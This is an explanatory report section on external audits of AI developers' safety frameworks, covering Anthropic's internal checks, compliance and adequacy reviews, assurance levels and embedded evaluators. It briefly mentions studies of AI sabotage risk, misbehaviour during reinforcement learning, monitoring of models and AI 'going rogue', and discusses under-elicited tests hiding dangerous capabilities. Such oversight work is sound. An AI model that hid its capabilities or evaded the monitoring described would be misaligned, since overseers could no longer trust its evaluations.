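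## How audits of frameworks are designed and who requires them

A regulator can punish a company for a bad report only after someone discovers that it is bad. Employees are well placed to notice, because they know what the company did. Outside auditors are more independent, but they need access, and so far companies have mostly decided which auditors to admit and what to show them.

### Checks inside the company

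Anthropic gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of carrying out its policy. The officer proposes changes to it, approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against it, interprets unclear passages and receives reports of possible violations. Having one person clearly responsible is useful, but the officer may have to handle a complaint about a decision he or she approved.

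Anthropic has tried to limit this problem. Staff can report anonymously, and they can go to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they can take it to a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board every quarter on all reports, including unfounded ones. Even if it confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it has to notify only the board, and "may" publish a notice. The lack of public notices is therefore weak evidence that nobody has broken the policy.

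The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive a risk report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The board and the Trust must approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. A stricter check is sensible here because almost any developer could make that argument.

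Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, any of whom might spot a false statement. (Until July 2026, it promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions.) But employees may gain from a successful launch too. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to be dishonest as a group when they shared the reward, and suggest that a release or a rising company valuation could have the same effect.

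### The gaps Anthropic reported

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run tests that it hadn't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer. It had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although on one reading the policy required an update. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

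Of the four lapses, the weak elicitation matters most because it can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic had recorded the problem in an internal report and thought a large underestimate of capabilities was unlikely. The company judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. This is plausible for the models of 2024, but nobody outside the company checked that judgment.

Anthropic responded to three of the four by changing the rule. It extended the testing interval to six months, clarified the wording on the autonomy tasks and dropped the fixed buffer. For the fourth, elicitation, it promised to change its own conduct by tracking the gaps systematically. The old rules may well have been bad, but a company that decides for itself whether the rule or its own behaviour was at fault will be tempted to blame the rule.

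Anthropic's public log of policy updates has no similar list between then and May 2026. The company may have complied better or stopped publishing its lapses, and an outside review could determine which.

### How a compliance review works

Anthropic promises to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but doesn't promise to publish the result. Homewood and colleagues note that G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has also committed to such reviews. No compliance review of any developer's safety framework seems to be public yet.

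Homewood and colleagues discuss six choices in designing a compliance review, starting with who conducts it. The big accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect confidential information, but they know little about the most advanced AI models. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths, and they had never done a compliance review when the paper came out in 2025. An accounting firm could therefore lead the review and hire an evaluation group to help.

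The reviewers then need evidence from several sources. An organisation chart shows who should have approved a test, but they need the approval email to see who did. An interview may reveal that the approver hadn't read the results, and system logs show whether the test ran. But deeper access also gives the reviewers more confidential information to protect.

Reviewers can judge compliance by assessing each promise in the framework directly, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. Alternatively, someone can first translate the promises into controls, which are specific practices that a reviewer can mark as present or absent.

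The company can then publish nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report. Members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators keep their reviews confidential, though a plant may disclose that it has had one. Such a statement barely helps a reader decide whether to believe a model report, since a company that failed its review could make it too. Even the most thorough option that Homewood and colleagues recommend gives the public only a summary, while governments and large customers get more.

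When a company fails a review, it has to decide whether to carry on as before or delay certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it has fixed the problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest that it decide in advance which failures would delay which actions. Otherwise, it will have to judge how serious a failure is while a launch is on hold.

The last choice is when to review. Annual reviews are predictable, so staff may follow the rules more carefully for only a few weeks each year. Tying a review to a release encourages that extra care when it matters most, but can delay the launch. Homewood and colleagues settle on annual reviews even for ambitious companies. Because new models come out every few months, most of these reviews would cover releases that had already happened.

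### One promise, three controls

Suppose the company behind Heron has promised to "test our models regularly with good elicitation". Nobody could show that it had broken this promise, because the company could always say that its testing was regular enough and its elicitation good enough. These three controls would make the promise checkable.

| Control | Evidence that the company met it |
|---|---|
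| Staff finish the full set of dangerous-capability evaluations on the most capable model within six months of the previous round, and before any release | Dated test logs that identify the model version, compared with training records and launch dates |
| In every test the model has its refusals switched off, can reason step by step, has the relevant tools and gets at least ten attempts. Staff record any exception, with the reason, before they see the score | Settings and full transcripts for tests that the reviewer picks at random, and the dates on the exceptions |
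| A separate team spends two weeks trying to raise the scores. If any score rises by more than five percentage points, staff repeat that test with the better method before the company makes a finding | The separate team's working records, both sets of scores, the date of the finding and interviews with the people involved |

Testing with the required settings would have revealed the weak elicitation that Anthropic reported in 2024. The separate team is needed because any list of techniques soon becomes incomplete.

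Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, so they take a sample. Suppose the company ran 30 tests in a year and used the wrong settings in 6 of them. If a reviewer checks $n$ tests at random, the chance of finding at least one bad one is

$$1 - \binom{24}{n} \Big/ \binom{30}{n}.$$

The chance is about 70 per cent for 5 tests and 93 per cent for 10. It could be zero if the company picks the sample.

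Controls can also be too rigid. A company that took three extra days to improve its tests, as Anthropic did, would fail the first control even though the delay was useful. The reviewer should report both the failure and the reason for it, and let readers decide how much the failure matters.

A more serious weakness is that the company, or a firm it hires, usually writes the controls. The company could require two attempts per question instead of ten and still get a perfect audit result every year. Readers therefore need to see the controls as well as the auditor's verdict.

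### What an adequacy review adds

In an adequacy review, auditors would ask whether ten attempts is close to the number a determined attacker would make, whether six months between rounds is too long given how fast models improve, and whether the tests measure the danger at all. A developer that promised tests only "where appropriate" and then ran none might pass a compliance review but should fail an adequacy review.

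METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are adequacy reviews, since METR checks whether each report's argument supports its conclusion. Adequacy reviews take more expertise than compliance reviews, and two competent reviewers can disagree for the same reasons that Mara and Tom did. Compliance reviews are therefore easier to require by law. But if a law required only compliance reviews, the companies with the weakest promises could most easily get a clean result.

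### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor checked.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors take on trust | What they can find | What can escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Several versions of one system, its reasoning and some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
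| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the models' inner workings, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | That the samples are typical and nobody is deceiving them | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results, a released model that differs from the one tested | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or the hardware, or involves several parties |
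| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Surprise inspections, tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware itself | Almost nothing | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

A software fault cut off the long answers of one version of Heron, so the company reported 41 per cent when the true score was 58. An auditor at AAL-1 would notice only if their own tests happened to cover the same ability. An auditor at AAL-2 reruns some of the company's tests and could get 58. If the company had also secretly trained a stronger version of Heron, an auditor would probably need AAL-3 to find it.

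The levels measure confidence in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor at AAL-4 could report with near certainty that a company's safeguards are very poor.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing work at AAL-1 and counted METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the earliest examples. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for now, but thought both might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. METR's November assessment of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including months of work, staff interviews and data on unreleased models, but nobody seems to have formally assigned it a level.

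Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the model or its safeguards change materially, since an accurate finding can become misleading within weeks. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already may. This would restore some of the pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom described, because an auditor who knows a test exists can tell readers the company withheld it.

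### When Anthropic has to invite a reviewer

Anthropic says it is working toward regular outside review of its risk reports. But it has to obtain a review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed its AI research threshold, and the report is "significantly redacted", so that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusion.

The redaction condition is well designed because the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare that it holds. The capability condition is weaker because Anthropic's own judgment about the threshold decides whether a review is required, though a review is most useful when the company and outsiders might disagree about that judgment. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July 2026, but Anthropic had not concluded this, so the August risk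 report didn't trigger the rule.

Once the rule applies, its terms are fairly strong. Reviewers see the whole report except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require the company to withhold, though Anthropic may split the report among several reviewers. They can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and their success can't depend entirely on working for Anthropic and similar companies. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also assess whether the redactions were justified.

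The timing is less satisfactory. The chief executive and the officer approve the report before outside reviewers get it, which happens within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic asks for the reviewers' comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust see the report, and may later require this.

Since 29 April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review of all or part of any risk report, whatever the model's abilities. It must also approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and no published review seems to have come from such a request. However, outsiders might not know if the Trust had used this power, because it can ask for a review to be private.

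### What other developers promise

Few other developers have promised anything as specific. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI has committed to third-party audits of its security controls, which could show whether the company protects its models from theft but not whether it was right to rate a model below its High capability threshold. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework leaves outside evaluation of capabilities largely to OpenAI's discretion. The Seoul commitments cover internal accountability and are loosely worded on outside tests. A draft of the EU's Code of Practice recommended that developers assess whether they would keep to their own frameworks, which they could do without an outside auditor.

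A company can arrange outside review even if its framework has no clause requiring it. METR's reviews of Anthropic were voluntary, and OpenAI has brought in outside testers for years. But a company can let a voluntary arrangement lapse when a result would be embarrassing, without breaking any commitment.

### Laws that require an audit

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's reporting law by requiring annual audits from 2028, so developers would no longer decide whether to be audited. How much this achieves will depend on what auditors have to examine and who chooses them. If auditors only have to confirm that a company has a framework and signs its reports, they could do so without examining any tests.

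Two California bills from 2025 concern auditors, though legislators may have changed either bill since. As introduced, AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state. SB 813 as introduced would let the state approve private organisations to certify developers, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would have to check the certifiers' work and be willing to remove bad ones.

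### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could apparently satisfy the accord with either, though an evaluator might test one model for one ability while an auditor might examine how the whole company makes decisions. The accord did not specify who would pay the auditor or evaluator, what they would see or to whom they would report.

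Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outsiders had usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator inside the company might also see tests left out of the model report, including any that staff repeated until they got the score they wanted.

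### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consultancy, as an embedded evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and talking to several other organisations. OpenAI's agreements with its four outside groups followed a month later.

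The terms differ a good deal. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic, described in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, with Apollo's at OpenAI, described by Zvi and Boise State Public Radio.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff only, unless Apollo involves OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
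| Out of reach | Customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and, as a rule, model architecture | Internal Slack messages |
| Publication | No veto. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories fixed beforehand | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| If the company removes too much | METR can say so publicly | Apollo can explain how this limits its conclusions |

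Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that testers reran an evaluation until a model passed. If the logs no longer exist and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also lets the company decide whether Apollo can publish findings for which employees are the only source.

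The other three groups at OpenAI have narrower tasks. METR is studying misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has also preliminarily agreed to test the monitoring. Transluce is looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended, according to ITPro. Goodfire examines models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme overall but concludes it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

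By early December, the pledges had led to real access at both companies and to METR's published assessments of research pace and risk at Anthropic. Apollo plans two reports on OpenAI. None of the tasks OpenAI has described is a compliance review of its framework. At Anthropic, SecureBio could check a biology finding.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. This method would suit threshold findings. For example, OpenAI would state that a model is below Critical in biology and list the evidence, and the evaluator would try to disprove the claim.

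### Security and cost

Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets, and they have some reason to. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a review of cloud security and later used it to access data at the bank Capital One. They also cite 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But banks, which have at least as much to protect, routinely admit outside reviewers. A developer can require reviewers to read sensitive files on its premises, log every file they open, and divide the material among several people. Reviewers may also find weaknesses that the company had missed.

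Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2 and several million dollars a year at higher levels. Senior staff time and any launch delay would probably cost more than the fee. The fee itself would be a burden for a small developer, which is a good reason to require demanding audits only from companies with the most capable models.

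### Too few auditors

Few people know enough about the most capable models to audit them, and the same groups appear at company after company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in teams backed by decades of established practice. Six people given everything an employee receives could spend most of their time reading it.

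He is right that six people can't vouch for the whole company, but they could check one threshold finding properly. A narrow question therefore suits a small team better than general oversight does.

The shortage of auditors also limits their access. Clubic reports that Anthropic normally withholds its model architecture from METR because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. With more auditors, each could work for one developer at a time, and developers would have less reason to withhold information. But training auditors takes years, and if a law requires annual audits before enough people are qualified, the audits will probably be superficial.

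### Box-ticking and frightened employees

An audit can end up checking only whether documents exist. If a control requires a quarterly meeting about new threats, a company can hold a ten-minute meeting and file a record of it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and methods instead of confirming the company's, and to look at how the company makes decisions in practice. This makes audits harder to game but also harder to compare, since two auditors might test different things. A short list of fixed controls, plus some time for the auditor to follow up on anything unusual, seems a reasonable compromise.

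Auditors' ability to follow up depends on employees being willing to talk. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, Formosa Deportiva reports. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties, and an auditor can't easily measure what employees leave out. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys, protection for whistleblowers and clear advice on what employees may share. That advice would have to come before the first interview to do much good.

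### Auditors chosen by the audited

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported pollution more truthfully after the plants stopped choosing and paying them. AI developers still choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial dealings with the company they assess. Even if Accenture does careful work, readers can't tell whether it softened a finding to protect the partnership.

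Refusing payment, as METR does, solves only part of this, since an evaluator still needs the developer to grant access. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, standard terms so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a body to oversee auditors, like the one for accounting firms in the United States. The Trust's right to approve Anthropic's reviewers is a small step in this direction, though Anthropic still proposes them.

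Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would achieve little while only a handful of groups can do the work and every developer knows them. Gujarat's surprise rechecks would be easier to copy. A government institute could rerun one in ten of the tests in an audited report on the stored version of the model and publish the original and new scores. Neither the developer nor its auditor would know beforehand which tests the institute would pick.
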